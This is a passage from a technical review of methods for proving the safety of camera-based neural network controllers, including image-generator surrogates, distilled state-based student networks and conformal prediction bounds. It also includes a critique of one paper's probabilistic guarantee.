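High recall would support the coverage premise if similar images always led to similar actions. How much the actions can differ depends on the controller's Lipschitz constant *L*, the most its action can change per unit of distance between two images. If a real image lies within distance *r* of a generated one, the two actions differ by at most *L* · *r*.

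Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 20 degrees of steering per unit of distance and that every real image lies within 0.3 of a generated one. The steering angle for a real image can then differ by up to 6 degrees from the angle for the nearby generated image. For the taxiing cell with a range of −7.5 to −5 degrees, covering the real camera widens the range to −13.5 to 1 degree. At the original limits, the aircraft always turns back towards the centre line. At 1 degree it turns further outwards, and after one second its nose may point 5.2 degrees away from the line. If the distance were at most 0.03, the wider range would be −8.1 to −4.4 degrees, and the aircraft would still turn back.

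The real taxiing controller is sensitive enough for the gap between generated and real images to matter. Katz and colleagues note that changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.088 each gives the same distance. When Julian and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would make this aircraft fail, they drove it off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, a distance of no more than 0.32 per image. In Akinwande and colleagues' fidelity test, the small generator's image was typically about 0.46 from the real one, though the latents were fixed at the middle of their range, so the best match would be closer.

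Julian and colleagues looked for the most harmful changes, and a generator's errors are unlikely to be as harmful. But a proof has to hold in the worst case, so it cannot assume the errors are harmless. Without a proven limit on *L*, or a direct bound on the controller's response to all images near the generated ones, we can infer little about the controller's actions from recall.

Recall can also reject a surrogate that reproduces the controller's behaviour almost perfectly. When Geng and colleagues gave the control loss its highest weight, the MountainCar images became much less accurate, so the model would score poorly on recall. Yet the simulated car's state differed from the real car's by no more than 0.06 per cent of the state range on average.

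Comparing actions directly would test the coverage premise more closely. For each real image with a known state, an engineer would run the controller and check whether its action falls within the verifier's range for the cell containing that state. The share of images that pass would be a recall score for actions. This test would not need an image distance or a Lipschitz constant, but it would still cover only the images tested.

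### What training images leave out

Katz and colleagues computed recall on the same 10,000 images they had used to train the large generator. A network usually reproduces its training images better than new ones, so the measured recall is probably too high. Testing on new images from the same source would fix this problem, but a more serious one would remain.

All 10,000 images come from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, starting about 300 metres from the runway's beginning. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers that stretch in 40 seconds. Skid marks or worn paint further along could look different from anything on it. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The recall score does not measure whether the generator can produce an image of a wet runway at dusk, because no such image was used to calculate it.

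Collecting more images helps with conditions that are merely uncommon. If the surrogate covers all of 10,000 new images drawn independently from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, then with 95 per cent confidence the share of images it does not cover is below about 1 in 3,300. At one image per second, that could still be about one uncovered image an hour. A single uncovered image rarely causes an accident, but the proof no longer applies once the controller has responded to one with an action outside the permitted range.

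### Proofs for randomly chosen starting states

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the missing link as an explicit assumption. For every state and every condition, the real image must lie within a distance *ε* of some image that the generator can draw in that state:

sup over *s*, *ξ* of inf over *z* of ‖*h*(*s*, *ξ*) − *G*(*z*, *s*)‖ ≤ *ε*.

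Here "sup" refers to the worst real image and "inf" to its best match. In Katz and colleagues' terms, recall must be 100 per cent at the threshold *ε* for every image the camera could record.

Given this assumption, the surrogate's reachable set contains the real one, as long as the verifier considers every image within *ε* of a generated image. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument as before. It needs no Lipschitz constant, because the verifier bounds the controller's response to these images directly.

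They then relax what the verifier has to prove about starting states. Dividing all the starting states into cells and verifying each one is slow, so they draw *N* starting states at random and verify each separately. A sampled state passes if no sequence of latent values can lead from it to an unsafe state within *K* steps. If *V* of the *N* states pass, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

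share of starting states that are safe ≥ *V*/*N* − √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*N*).

Ma and colleagues call the method semi-probabilistic verification because it treats the starting state as random but allows for the worst possible images. The bound is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of starting states, provided the sample and the vehicle's actual starting states come from the same one.

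In the experiments, *N* is 2,000 and *δ* is 0.05, so the square root is 0.030. If 1,900 states pass, at least 92 per cent of starting states are safe. Even if all 2,000 pass, the formula guarantees no more than 97 per cent. Much of that shortfall arises because the formula is loose when nearly every state passes. An exact calculation for the same result would guarantee about 99.8 per cent.

Sampling more starting states tightens the bound but does not narrow the coverage gap, because every proof uses the same generator and the same assumption about *ε*. For example, if the generator cannot produce images of a wet runway, sampling more starting states will not reveal that.

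To test the assumption, Ma and colleagues took real images from a separate test set and searched for the latent values that best reproduced each one, using generators with 2 to 64 latent variables. The average squared error fell quickly as the number of latents grew, and even a fairly small number gave good matches. They describe the result as pessimistic because the search can stop at a local minimum and miss the best match.

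It is pessimistic for any single image, but the average is not, because the assumption concerns the worst image. A test set might contain 100 images of 128 pixels each, 99 with a mean squared error of 0.001 and one with an error of 0.1. The average error is 0.002, which looks excellent. But the 99 images lie a Euclidean distance of 0.36 from their best matches, and the last one lies 3.6 away. The assumption would then need an *ε* of at least 3.6, and a verifier that had to allow every image within that distance could prove very little. The main paper gives no value of *ε* for its experiments, so it is hard to say how large a gap the reported bounds allow for.

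### Training a controller against the surrogate

The main purpose of the method is to train controllers that are easier to verify. Training begins with a controller that already drives well, and the loss has two parts. One keeps the performance close to that of the original controller. The other penalises wide reachable sets. A verifier computes an upper and a lower bound on a safety score, such as the distance from the lane's centre, over *K* steps, and the safety loss is

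(|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (*K* − 1).

For example, if the bounds over 11 steps are 0.9 and −0.4 metres, the loss is 1.3/10 = 0.13. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the controller's weights to move both bounds towards zero.

Most starting states soon become easy, and further training on them would help little. The program therefore keeps a list of starting states with a high safety loss and draws part of each training batch from it, choosing the hardest ones more often. It also starts with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages.

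Ma and colleagues tested the method on a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car following a lane, a simulated drone, and a physical one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In all four settings, the method gave higher lower bounds on the probability of safety than three existing methods for training safe controllers. It also achieved clearly higher rewards than all three on the drone, whose 64-by-64-pixel images were the largest tested. One of the existing methods failed to train on the drone because it has to verify the controller over every possible image.

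These gains are in safety on generated images. The training loss encourages predictable behavior on images the generator produces, so it does not train the controller to behave well on images the generator leaves out. If the proof uses the same generator, it cannot show whether the controller is safe on those missing images. An independent test needs real images, preferably from conditions absent from the generator's training set.

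The miniature city comes closest to the real-camera case because its images come from a physical camera. Ma and colleagues took 400 pictures there, labelled each by hand with the car's state, and used them to adapt the generator from the simulated car. This brings the generator closer to a real camera, but 400 images are little evidence for an assumption about every image the camera might record.

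### Checking a model against new surroundings

An engineer can collect data where the vehicle will operate and estimate how likely a model is to fit that place, rather than assuming it fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. Its model records how often the perception network gives each possible estimate in each small region, or tile, of the state space, and contains no images.

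The first of the method's three steps builds the model from data collected in the original surroundings. If the network gives a certain estimate in 120 of 200 trials in one tile, the observed frequency is 0.6, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.53 to 0.67. Peper and colleagues compute such an interval for each estimate and widen it to allow for the number of possible estimates. They combine the intervals with the vehicle's controller and equations of motion in an interval Markov decision process, a model of random motion in which each probability is given as a range.

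Next, a program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. If the probability of a harmful estimate lies between 0.05 and 0.12, for instance, the program can assume 0.12. If the lowest probability of success is 1 − *β* and the confidence in the intervals is 1 − *α*, then a run in the original surroundings is guaranteed, with confidence 1 − *α*, to succeed with a probability of at least 1 − *β*.

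The last step tests the model in new surroundings. For each tile, the program starts by treating all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the new data. It draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and counts how many lie inside the original intervals. If 778 out of 1,000 do, the confidence for that tile is 0.778. If the overall confidence that the model fits is 1 − *γ*, the combined guarantee is that, with the same confidence, a run in the new surroundings succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − *β*.

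Widening the intervals makes them more likely to contain the new surroundings, which raises 1 − *γ*, but it also includes worse cases in the model checker's analysis, which lowers 1 − *β*. A generator's latent range involves the same trade-off, but here an engineer can quantify both effects.

### Two case studies

In a synthetic example, an agent crosses a square 12 units wide towards a waypoint near the opposite corner. It must come within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two walls. The agent knows its own position but receives only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With *α* at 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point much closer to the waypoint.

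They then shifted the estimates by a fixed amount to imitate new surroundings, and collected 1,000 runs for each shift.

| Shift in the estimates | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

*Selected results from Peper and colleagues.*

The method separates the original environment from the shifted ones perfectly, but the test is easy because even the smallest reported shift makes about half the runs fail. Peper and colleagues left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model. Engineers would most need the method for these smaller shifts, since a vehicle that fails half its runs has an obvious problem even without statistical analysis.

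Tile size also affects the result. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.695 but lowered the confidence that the model fits from 0.464 to 0.314.

The other case study is the MountainCar task. A network estimates the car's position from an image with random noise added, and the model has 1,008 tiles with 100 images for each. From two starting states, the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with a guaranteed probability of 0.9991. In both states, the car is close to the goal and at or near top speed. From the farther one, it has 0.25 units to go at 0.07 units per step, which takes about four steps, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the hill.

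Noise has a large effect on this network. In one example, the error in the estimated position rose from 0.01 without noise to 0.25 at the noise level used to build the model, and to 0.58 at five times that level. But the validation data for the mountain car had the same noise level as the original data, so this case study does not test the method in new surroundings.

### How much confidence the combined guarantee provides

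The reported values of 1 − *γ* are medians over the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data have very low confidence and would dominate a worst-case figure. But with a median of 0.78, almost half the tiles could have a confidence of zero, and the vehicle may have to pass through them. Their theorem requires the whole model to fit, so it does not support using the median.

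Even the lowest value among the tiles would overstate the probability that all of them fit. The method treats the tiles as independent, so that probability is the product of their values. If a run crosses 20 tiles and each has a confidence of 0.78, the probability that all 20 fit is less than 1 per cent. The vehicle may well be safe anyway, since a small misfit in one tile rarely causes a failure, but the theorem gives no guarantee unless every tile fits. The median is more useful as a warning signal, because it falls when the surroundings change.

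The confidence in the original intervals has a similar problem. The calculation divides *α* among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so with hundreds of tiles, the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability can be much larger than *α*.

The model also assumes that the conditions behind each estimate are drawn independently at each step. Suppose low sun makes one estimate in ten badly wrong, and five bad estimates in a row cause a crash. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the sun is low throughout one run in ten, and every estimate in those runs is bad, the vehicle crashes in one run in ten. Both cases can give the same frequencies in every tile, so the validation step cannot distinguish them. A generator whose latents may take any value at every step does cover glare that lasts a whole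 run, provided it can produce images with glare.

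## Replacing an image controller with small state-based controllers

A surrogate can also replace the controller, so that the verifier handles no images. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng et al., posted in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024) does this with small state-based networks.

The small networks are used only in the proof, and the image controller still drives the vehicle. The small networks could not drive it because they need its exact state at every step, which a vehicle that steers by camera does not have.

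### From recorded runs to a verdict

Given a region of starting states, the program draws states from it at random, runs the image controller from each one, and records the state, image and action at every step. This requires knowing the true state during the runs. Geng and colleagues suggest getting it from extra position sensors or human labelling in a controlled test facility.

The program then trains a small network to output the recorded action when given the recorded state. This is distillation, which Katz and colleagues also used to shrink their image generator. Here the image controller is the teacher and the small network is the student. The student's input is the state, so the input size doesn't depend on how many pixels the camera has.

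The POLAR tool computes the student's reachable tube from each cell of starting states. It approximates the student's action with a polynomial in the state, plus an interval that covers the approximation error. The polynomial keeps much of the action's dependence on the state, which plain interval bounds lose.

New runs from random starting states measure how far the teacher and student differ, and conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound on the difference. The program enlarges the tube by this bound, then checks whether the reachable set at the last step lies inside the goal.

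A cell can fail this check even though every simulation from it succeeds. If the discrepancy is above a preset threshold, the program halves the permitted imitation error, splits the cell at the midpoint of every dimension, and trains a new student for each piece. If the discrepancy is acceptable but the student's own tube is too wide, the program retrains the student to respond less sharply to changes in the state. Geng and colleagues report that this almost always narrows the tube, but it can increase the discrepancy, which can lead to another split. The program repeats these steps until the computing budget runs out.

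### Accurate students and smooth students

The student's Lipschitz constant *L*, defined here using distances between states instead of images, affects how fast reachable sets grow. If a box of states is 0.1 units across, the student's actions within it can differ by up to 2 units when *L* = 20 but only 0.2 when *L* = 2, so the smaller *L* gives a smaller next box.

In 2019, Fan, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, observed that this constant strongly affects the computation of reachable sets, and developed a way to reduce it during distillation. Geng and colleagues extended the method to teachers that take images as input. *Cocktail* (2021) pursued two similar aims, imitation and smoothness, when merging several expert controllers into a single network, and balanced them with a fixed weight.

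The two aims conflict wherever the teacher's action changes sharply between nearby states. If the action changes by 1 unit between two states that are 0.1 apart, a student with *L* = 4 can change its own action by only 0.4 between them. The student must therefore be wrong by at least 0.3 at one of the two states, however much data it is trained on.

Geng and colleagues compare the gradients of the two losses at each training step instead of fixing the losses' relative weight in advance. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the network's weights would raise it fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, training moves the weights opposite to the direction halfway between them, which lowers both losses.

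When the imitation and Lipschitz gradients conflict, imitation has priority. For example, a network with only two weights might have an imitation gradient of (3, 1) and a Lipschitz gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, which is negative, so they conflict. The program removes the part of the imitation gradient that lies along the Lipschitz gradient, which leaves (2, 2). A small step against (2, 2) lowers the imitation error and, to a first approximation, leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. Training ends when both losses are below their thresholds or the time limit expires.

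### Several local students

A small, smooth network can only roughly imitate a complicated teacher, but the task is easier if the network covers fewer starting states. For example, if the teacher's action is *x*² for *x* between 0 and 2 and each student is a straight line, the best single line has a maximum error of 0.5. Using two lines, one for each half of the range, reduces the maximum error to 0.125. The same principle applies to real students, which can also fit curves.

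Each student covers a region of starting states and imitates the teacher for the whole run from there, even after the vehicle leaves the region. The final result combines the enlarged tubes of all the students.

### Two kinds of discrepancy

Let *s*ₜ be the state at step *t* when the image controller *C* drives, and *ŝ*ₜ the state when the student *c* drives from the same starting point. The trajectory discrepancy of a run is

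max over *t* of ‖*s*ₜ − *ŝ*ₜ‖₁,

where the double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences in all the state variables. If two simulated cars are at most 0.03 apart in position and 0.01 apart in speed, both at the same step, the discrepancy is 0.04.

The action discrepancy compares what the two controllers do:

max over *t* of |*C*(*h*(*s*ₜ)) − *c*(*s*ₜ)|,

where *h*(*s*ₜ) is the camera's image in state *s*ₜ.

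Either number describes one run. To bound the discrepancy on new runs, Geng and colleagues measure it on 60 runs in each region and sort the results from smallest to largest. With *k* runs and a failure probability *α*, conformal prediction selects the result with rank (*k* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For 60 runs and *α* = 0.05, the formula gives 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, so the bound is the 58th smallest discrepancy. At this *α*, fewer than 19 runs would give no finite bound, because the rank would exceed the number of runs. Sixty is still a small sample, but it is large enough that the bound doesn't depend on the single worst run.

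Trajectory inflation widens the student's reachable tube by the bound after the reachability analysis. Suppose the tube puts the mountain car between 0.50 and 0.58 at the last step, and the goal is any position from 0.45 upwards. A bound of 0.04 widens the range to between 0.46 and 0.62, so the cell passes. A bound of 0.06 moves the lower limit to 0.44, so the cell fails.

Action inflation widens the student's range of actions at every step of the analysis. If the student's actions over a box lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, the tool allows every action between 0.1 and 0.6 and computes the next box from this wider range.

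*Bridging Dimensions* formally defines action discrepancy by comparing *C*(*h*(*s*ₜ)) with *c*(*ŝ*ₜ), unlike the formula above. Once the two runs diverge, this definition compares actions in different states. The algorithm in the appendix uses the same state for both controllers, as the analysis requires. POLAR uses a polynomial to relate the student's action to the state, so the bound must cover how far the teacher's action can be from the student's in that same state. Two controllers could choose equal actions in different states and still disagree whenever they are in the same state.

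### How small action errors accumulate

A small difference in action at every step can become a large difference in position. Consider a vehicle whose distance *x* from a line grows by 10 per cent per step if nobody corrects it:

*x*′ = 1.1*x* + *u*.

A student that applies *u* = −0.6*x* gives *x*′ = 0.5*x*, so the vehicle returns to the line. Suppose the teacher's action differs from the student's by up to 0.05 in every state. If *e* is the gap between the two vehicles, the gap one step later satisfies

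*e*′ ≤ *a* · *e* + 0.05,

with *a* = 0.5. Starting from zero, the gap can be 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.0875, but it always stays below 0.1. Each step halves the old gap before adding the new error.

If the student hardly responds to the state, *a* is close to 1.1, and the gap can reach about 2.9 after 20 steps and more than 150 after 60. The teacher and student disagree by the same 0.05 in both cases, but here the closed loop amplifies old errors instead of shrinking them.

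This also limits how smooth a student should be. In the example, bringing *a* down to 1 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.1, and bringing it down to 0.5 requires at least 0.6. A student with a smaller constant would give narrow action ranges, but its vehicle would drift away.

The same kind of growth occurs in imitation learning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a copied controller's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, no training method can avoid this using recorded demonstrations alone. The paper also shows that ordinary imitation avoids the problem when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies more varied data as one of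 its remedies.

Geng and colleagues draw the starting states evenly from a region, which provides some of that spread. But the training states still come from the teacher's runs, so a student that drifts off the teacher's path reaches states for which it has no examples. The proof still holds if the student imitates the teacher badly, because the measured discrepancy will be large and the tube will grow to match, but fewer cells will pass.

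Trajectory inflation should usually be less conservative than action inflation because action errors can partly cancel over time. For example, the actions in two real runs may differ by +0.05 at one step and −0.05 at the next, and the trajectory discrepancy includes only the effect that remains. Action inflation must allow for the full error at every step, always in the most harmful direction.

### Pendulum, mountain car and cartpole

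Geng and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated tasks. A pendulum starts up to 2 radians from upright and must be between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps. A mountain car starts in the valley and must be at position 0.45 or beyond after 60 steps. In the cartpole task, the pole's angle and the cart's position must both be within set limits after 20 steps. The check covers only the last step, so "safe" here means that the system is in its goal range at that step.

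The pendulum and mountain car teachers take a 64 by 64 pixel image and a speed as input. The pendulum teacher has 10 convolutional layers, and the mountain car and cartpole teachers have 12. Each student takes two state variables as input, or four for cartpole, and has two layers of 20 neurons each, with roughly 500 adjustable weights in total. The pendulum and cartpole experiments used up to four students, and the mountain car experiment used up to ten.

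As a baseline, Geng and colleagues also applied conformal prediction directly to the image controller's runs, without students or reachability analysis. They used the same data as for the other methods, with 3,840 runs for the pendulum and 4,320 for the mountain car. For cartpole they report 76,800 runs, about twice as many as 60 runs in each of its 625 regions would require.

The true positive rate is the share of truly safe cells that a method verified as safe. Precision is the share of verified cells that are truly safe.

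| Task | Measure (%) | Statistics only | Trajectory, one student | Trajectory, several | Action, one student | Action, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | True positives | 65.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| | Precision | 99.98 | 98.80 | 99.85 | 100 | 99.97 |
| Mountain car | True positives | 46.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| | Precision | 99.16 | 96.21 | 97.93 | 99.99 | 100 |
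| Cartpole | True positives | 67.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| | Precision | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Results from Geng and colleagues, with a failure probability of 0.05.*

With several students, trajectory inflation verified a larger share of the safe cells than the baseline on every task. The difference was largest for the mountain car, at 72.1 per cent against 46.9. Local students helped most on the pendulum, where they raised the share verified from 46.6 to 79.4 per cent. On the mountain car, they did not change the true positive rate but improved precision.

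Action inflation did worse than the baseline on two of the three tasks. With several students, it verified 72 per cent of the safe cells on the 20-step task, 41 per cent on the 30-step task and 27 per cent on the 60-step task. Accumulating errors would produce this order, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the horizon. Geng and colleagues attribute the especially poor results with a single student to loose bounds on the difference in actions.

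The reference labels are estimates. Geng and colleagues called a cell "truly safe" if ten simulations from random states in it all ended in the goal. If 5 per cent of the states in a cell lead to failure, all ten simulations will still succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and the cell will be wrongly labelled safe. A method that verifies this cell is then credited with a true positive, which a method that correctly refuses to verify it does not get. The precision figures are therefore somewhat inflated, and a score of 100 per cent does not mean that every state in the verified cells is safe.

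Verification took about six hours per task with either method. For the pendulum, it covered 40,000 cells, each 0.01 units wide in both variables. The discrepancy bounds are much coarser, since one bound, computed from 60 runs, applies to a square of 625 cells.

Geng and colleagues blame the pendulum failures on narrow safety margins, which leave little room for padding of any kind. Trajectory inflation probably did not cause most of the failures. They write that the discrepancies were so small that the plots of the tubes looked the same before and after inflation.

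### One image for each state

The method assumes that each state always produces the same image, but it doesn't require a formula for this mapping or a learned model of it. The audience was curious about this mapping when Geng presented the work in Milan, according to the University of Florida's *Yuang presents high dimensional reachability at FM*.

The assumption fails outdoors, where the light changes. Suppose that for one state, the image controller steers at −7 degrees at noon and −5 degrees at dusk. The student receives the same input both times and gives the same output, so it is wrong by at least 1 degree in one of the two cases. If all the test runs were at noon, the measured discrepancy would not include the dusk error, and the enlarged tube might not contain the vehicle's path at dusk.

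Engineers could let the lighting vary at random between test runs. The discrepancy would then include the effects of lighting, as long as the lighting in operation followed the same distribution. But the tubes would have to be wide enough to contain the resulting spread, and the published theorem does not describe this case.

The distillation method measures the controller's responses to images from the camera itself, so for the conditions it tests, it does not need the coverage premise that a proof with an image generator depends on. However, its conclusion holds only with a stated probability for random starting states, and it has no latent variable whose range could represent the weather.

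Akinwande and colleagues object that deterministic world models, which share this assumption, give the verifier no environmental variation to bound. The objection applies equally to a student that reads only the state.

Geng and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters by adding random noise to the state before the simulator drew the image, so the controller saw the view from a slightly wrong position.

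| Task | Trajectory: no noise | Low noise | High noise | Action: no noise | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79.4 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| Mountain car | 72.1 | 68.0 | 41.9 | 26.6 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| Cartpole | 74.5 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 60.4 |

*True positive rates in per cent with several students, from Geng and colleagues.*

High noise means a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (almost 6 degrees) in the pendulum's angle and 0.1 in the car's position. Precision stayed above 97 per cent throughout, so the noise mainly left more safe cells unverified.

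The noise resembles a misaligned camera more than a change in the weather, because every noisy image is still one that the simulator renders for some nearby state, with the same lighting and background. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of fog or glare.

### Inflation in later work

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a further test of trajectory inflation, using a surrogate for the camera. In the December 2025 version of their camera-model study, *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, they ran the same image controller with real and generated images, measured how far the two runs diverged, and enlarged the final reachable set by the conformal bound on that divergence. The revised version leaves such a transfer from generated to real images to future work.

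Inflation reduced the pass rate among successful cells from 96 to 94 per cent for the mountain car, from 93 to 65 per cent for the pendulum, and from 85 to 13 per cent for cartpole.

The cartpole bound was 0.093, and the goal allows the pole to lean at most 12 degrees, or 0.209 radians. The method widens the reachable set's angle by 0.093 radians on each side, so the original set had to stay within about 6.7 degrees. Geng, Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the way cartpole amplifies small errors. The choice of distance may also have contributed, because the bound covers the summed differences in all the state variables and the method adds the whole sum to the angle. A run with an error of 0.08 in the cart's position and 0.01 in the angle would widen the angle by 0.09. Since the goal concerns only the angle, a bound on the angle alone would suffice, and it would be no larger than the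 bound on the sum.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) lists *Bridging Dimensions* among methods that have a persistent problem with overly conservative reachable sets, particularly over long horizons. To address this, it uses different error bounds in different parts of the state space.

The same approach works for single networks outside a control loop. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) deals with networks that label every pixel of an image. It describes an earlier method that trains a small network to imitate the large one, computes guaranteed bounds on the small network's outputs, and widens those bounds by a conformal error bound. As with the students, if the imitation is poor, the result is still correct but may be too loose to use.

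*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the student, rather than the teacher, to drive the vehicle. The teacher is a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers design it to tolerate a stated error in its actions, then train a network to replace it and certify that the network stays within that error. The network therefore inherits the teacher's guarantees. An image controller can't serve as this kind of teacher, because its safety has yet to be established.

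Geng and colleagues want to replace their sampled discrepancy with an exhaustive comparison. Ruchkin (2024), a poster on the project, proposes satisfiability solving, which searches for any input on which two networks differ by more than a given amount. A solver could compare two small networks that read the same state. But to compare a student with an image controller, it would also need a description of which image corresponds to each state, and the students were trained to avoid needing that description.

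## What a 95 per cent guarantee covers

In each region of starting states, Geng and colleagues compared an image controller with its small student on 60 runs, then enlarged the student's reachable tube by the 58th smallest discrepancy. They give the result a confidence of 95 per cent, which a reader could take to mean any of the following:

- If the vehicle starts in a random state, its run stays inside the enlarged tube with a probability of 95 per cent.
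- At least 95 per cent of the starting states lead to runs that stay inside this particular tube.
- With a probability of 95 per cent, the tube contains the runs from every starting state.

Conformal prediction proves only the claim about a random run. With a small change, the method would also prove the claim about the share of states. In Theorem 1, *Bridging Dimensions* makes the claim about every state, but that claim is false in general.

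### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Conformal prediction requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs from randomly drawn starting states meet this condition, provided the student was fixed before the runs began.

Imagine one more run after the 60, and sort all 61 discrepancies from smallest to largest. If there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the 61 places. It is no larger than the 58th smallest of the other 60 exactly when it lands in one of the lowest 58 places, so

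probability that the bound holds for the new run = 58/61 ≈ 0.951.

The 57th smallest would give 57/61, or 0.934, which is below 0.95. Ties can only raise the probability. The argument uses no facts about the controller, the camera or the distribution of the errors.

If the bound holds for a run of the image controller, the tube contains that run, because the student's run from the same starting state lies in the student's own tube and the two runs are never further apart than the bound. Each run's score is its largest discrepancy over all steps, so a single bound covers the whole horizon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, score whole runs the same way and note that longer horizons therefore need no extra calibration runs.

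*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) also enlarges a model's reachable sets by a conformal bound on the largest error in a run. Its guarantee covers only a new random run from the same distribution.

### Lucky and unlucky calibrations

The 95.1 per cent figure is an average over every set of 60 runs that might have been drawn. Engineers draw one set and keep the resulting bound. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that repeating the calibration would give a different bound, which would cover a different share of future cases.

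*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives how this share varies. When the threshold is the 58th smallest of 60 errors and there are no ties, the share follows a Beta(58, 3) distribution, with a mean of 95.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

The chance of an unlucky calibration can be worked out by hand. Take the 5 per cent of starting states with the largest discrepancies. The bound is the third largest of the 60 measured errors, so it covers less than 95 per cent of the states whenever at most two of the 60 runs start in that group. The probability of this is

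0.95⁶⁰ + 60 · 0.05 · 0.95⁵⁹ + 1,770 · 0.05² · 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.046 + 0.145 + 0.226 = 0.417,

where 1,770 is the number of ways to choose two runs out of 60. About 42 per cent of calibrations therefore give a bound that covers less than 95 per cent of the starting states, and about 5 per cent give one that covers less than 90 per cent.

A larger sample brings coverage closer to 95 per cent, but coverage still falls below that level almost as often as with a smaller sample. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 runs, coverage falls short in 43.6 per cent of calibrations. In 1,000 repetitions on a simulated system, it fell short in 44.2 per cent.

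The tube may contain a larger share of runs than the bound guarantees. A run that strays too far from the student's run can still stay inside the tube, because the tube also contains the student's runs from other states and some padding. The calculation does not include this effect, and the 60 discrepancies do not measure it.

### From a random run to every run

Theorem 1 of *Bridging Dimensions* states that the enlarged tube contains the image controller's entire reachable tube with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The proof correctly derives a bound that holds with that probability for a randomly drawn starting state. Geng and colleagues then infer from this confidence in the trajectory differences that the reachable set containing all the trajectories has the same confidence. This does not follow, because each random run can have a high probability of being covered even when there is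 almost no chance that all of them are.

Suppose the student copies the image controller exactly from 99 per cent of the starting states. From the other 1 per cent, the controller misreads the view and the vehicle ends up far outside the student's tube. The enlarged tube contains those runs only if the third largest measured error comes from one of them, so at least three of the 60 calibration runs must start in the 1 per cent. The probability that at most two do is

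0.99⁶⁰ + 60 · 0.01 · 0.99⁵⁹ + 1,770 · 0.01² · 0.99⁵⁸ = 0.547 + 0.332 + 0.099 = 0.978.

The tube therefore contains every run in only 2.2 per cent of calibrations, not the 95 per cent stated in the theorem. A random run still stays inside the tube more than 99 per cent of the time, so the conformal guarantee holds comfortably.

Collecting more data in the same way makes the theorem fail more often. With 6,000 runs, the bound would be the 300th largest error, but only about 60 runs would start in the bad 1 per cent, so the bound would almost never cover their errors. Using the largest of the original 60 errors as the bound would help, but it would still miss the bad states in 55 per cent of calibrations.

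*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in sampling methods generally. An estimated set can miss a thin or distant part of the true reachable set and still satisfy a bound on the missed probability, because few random runs reach that part.

The experiments in *Bridging Dimensions* are also hard to reconcile with its theorems. Theorem 3 extends the claim to the final verdict, giving a probability of at least 95 per cent that every cell declared safe is safe. The paper reports 12 experiments, which combine three tasks, two ways of inflating the tube, and one or several students. In seven of them precision was below 100 per cent, so at least one cell declared safe contained a starting state from which a simulation missed the goal. If the theorem were true, the expected number of such experiments would be at most 0.6.

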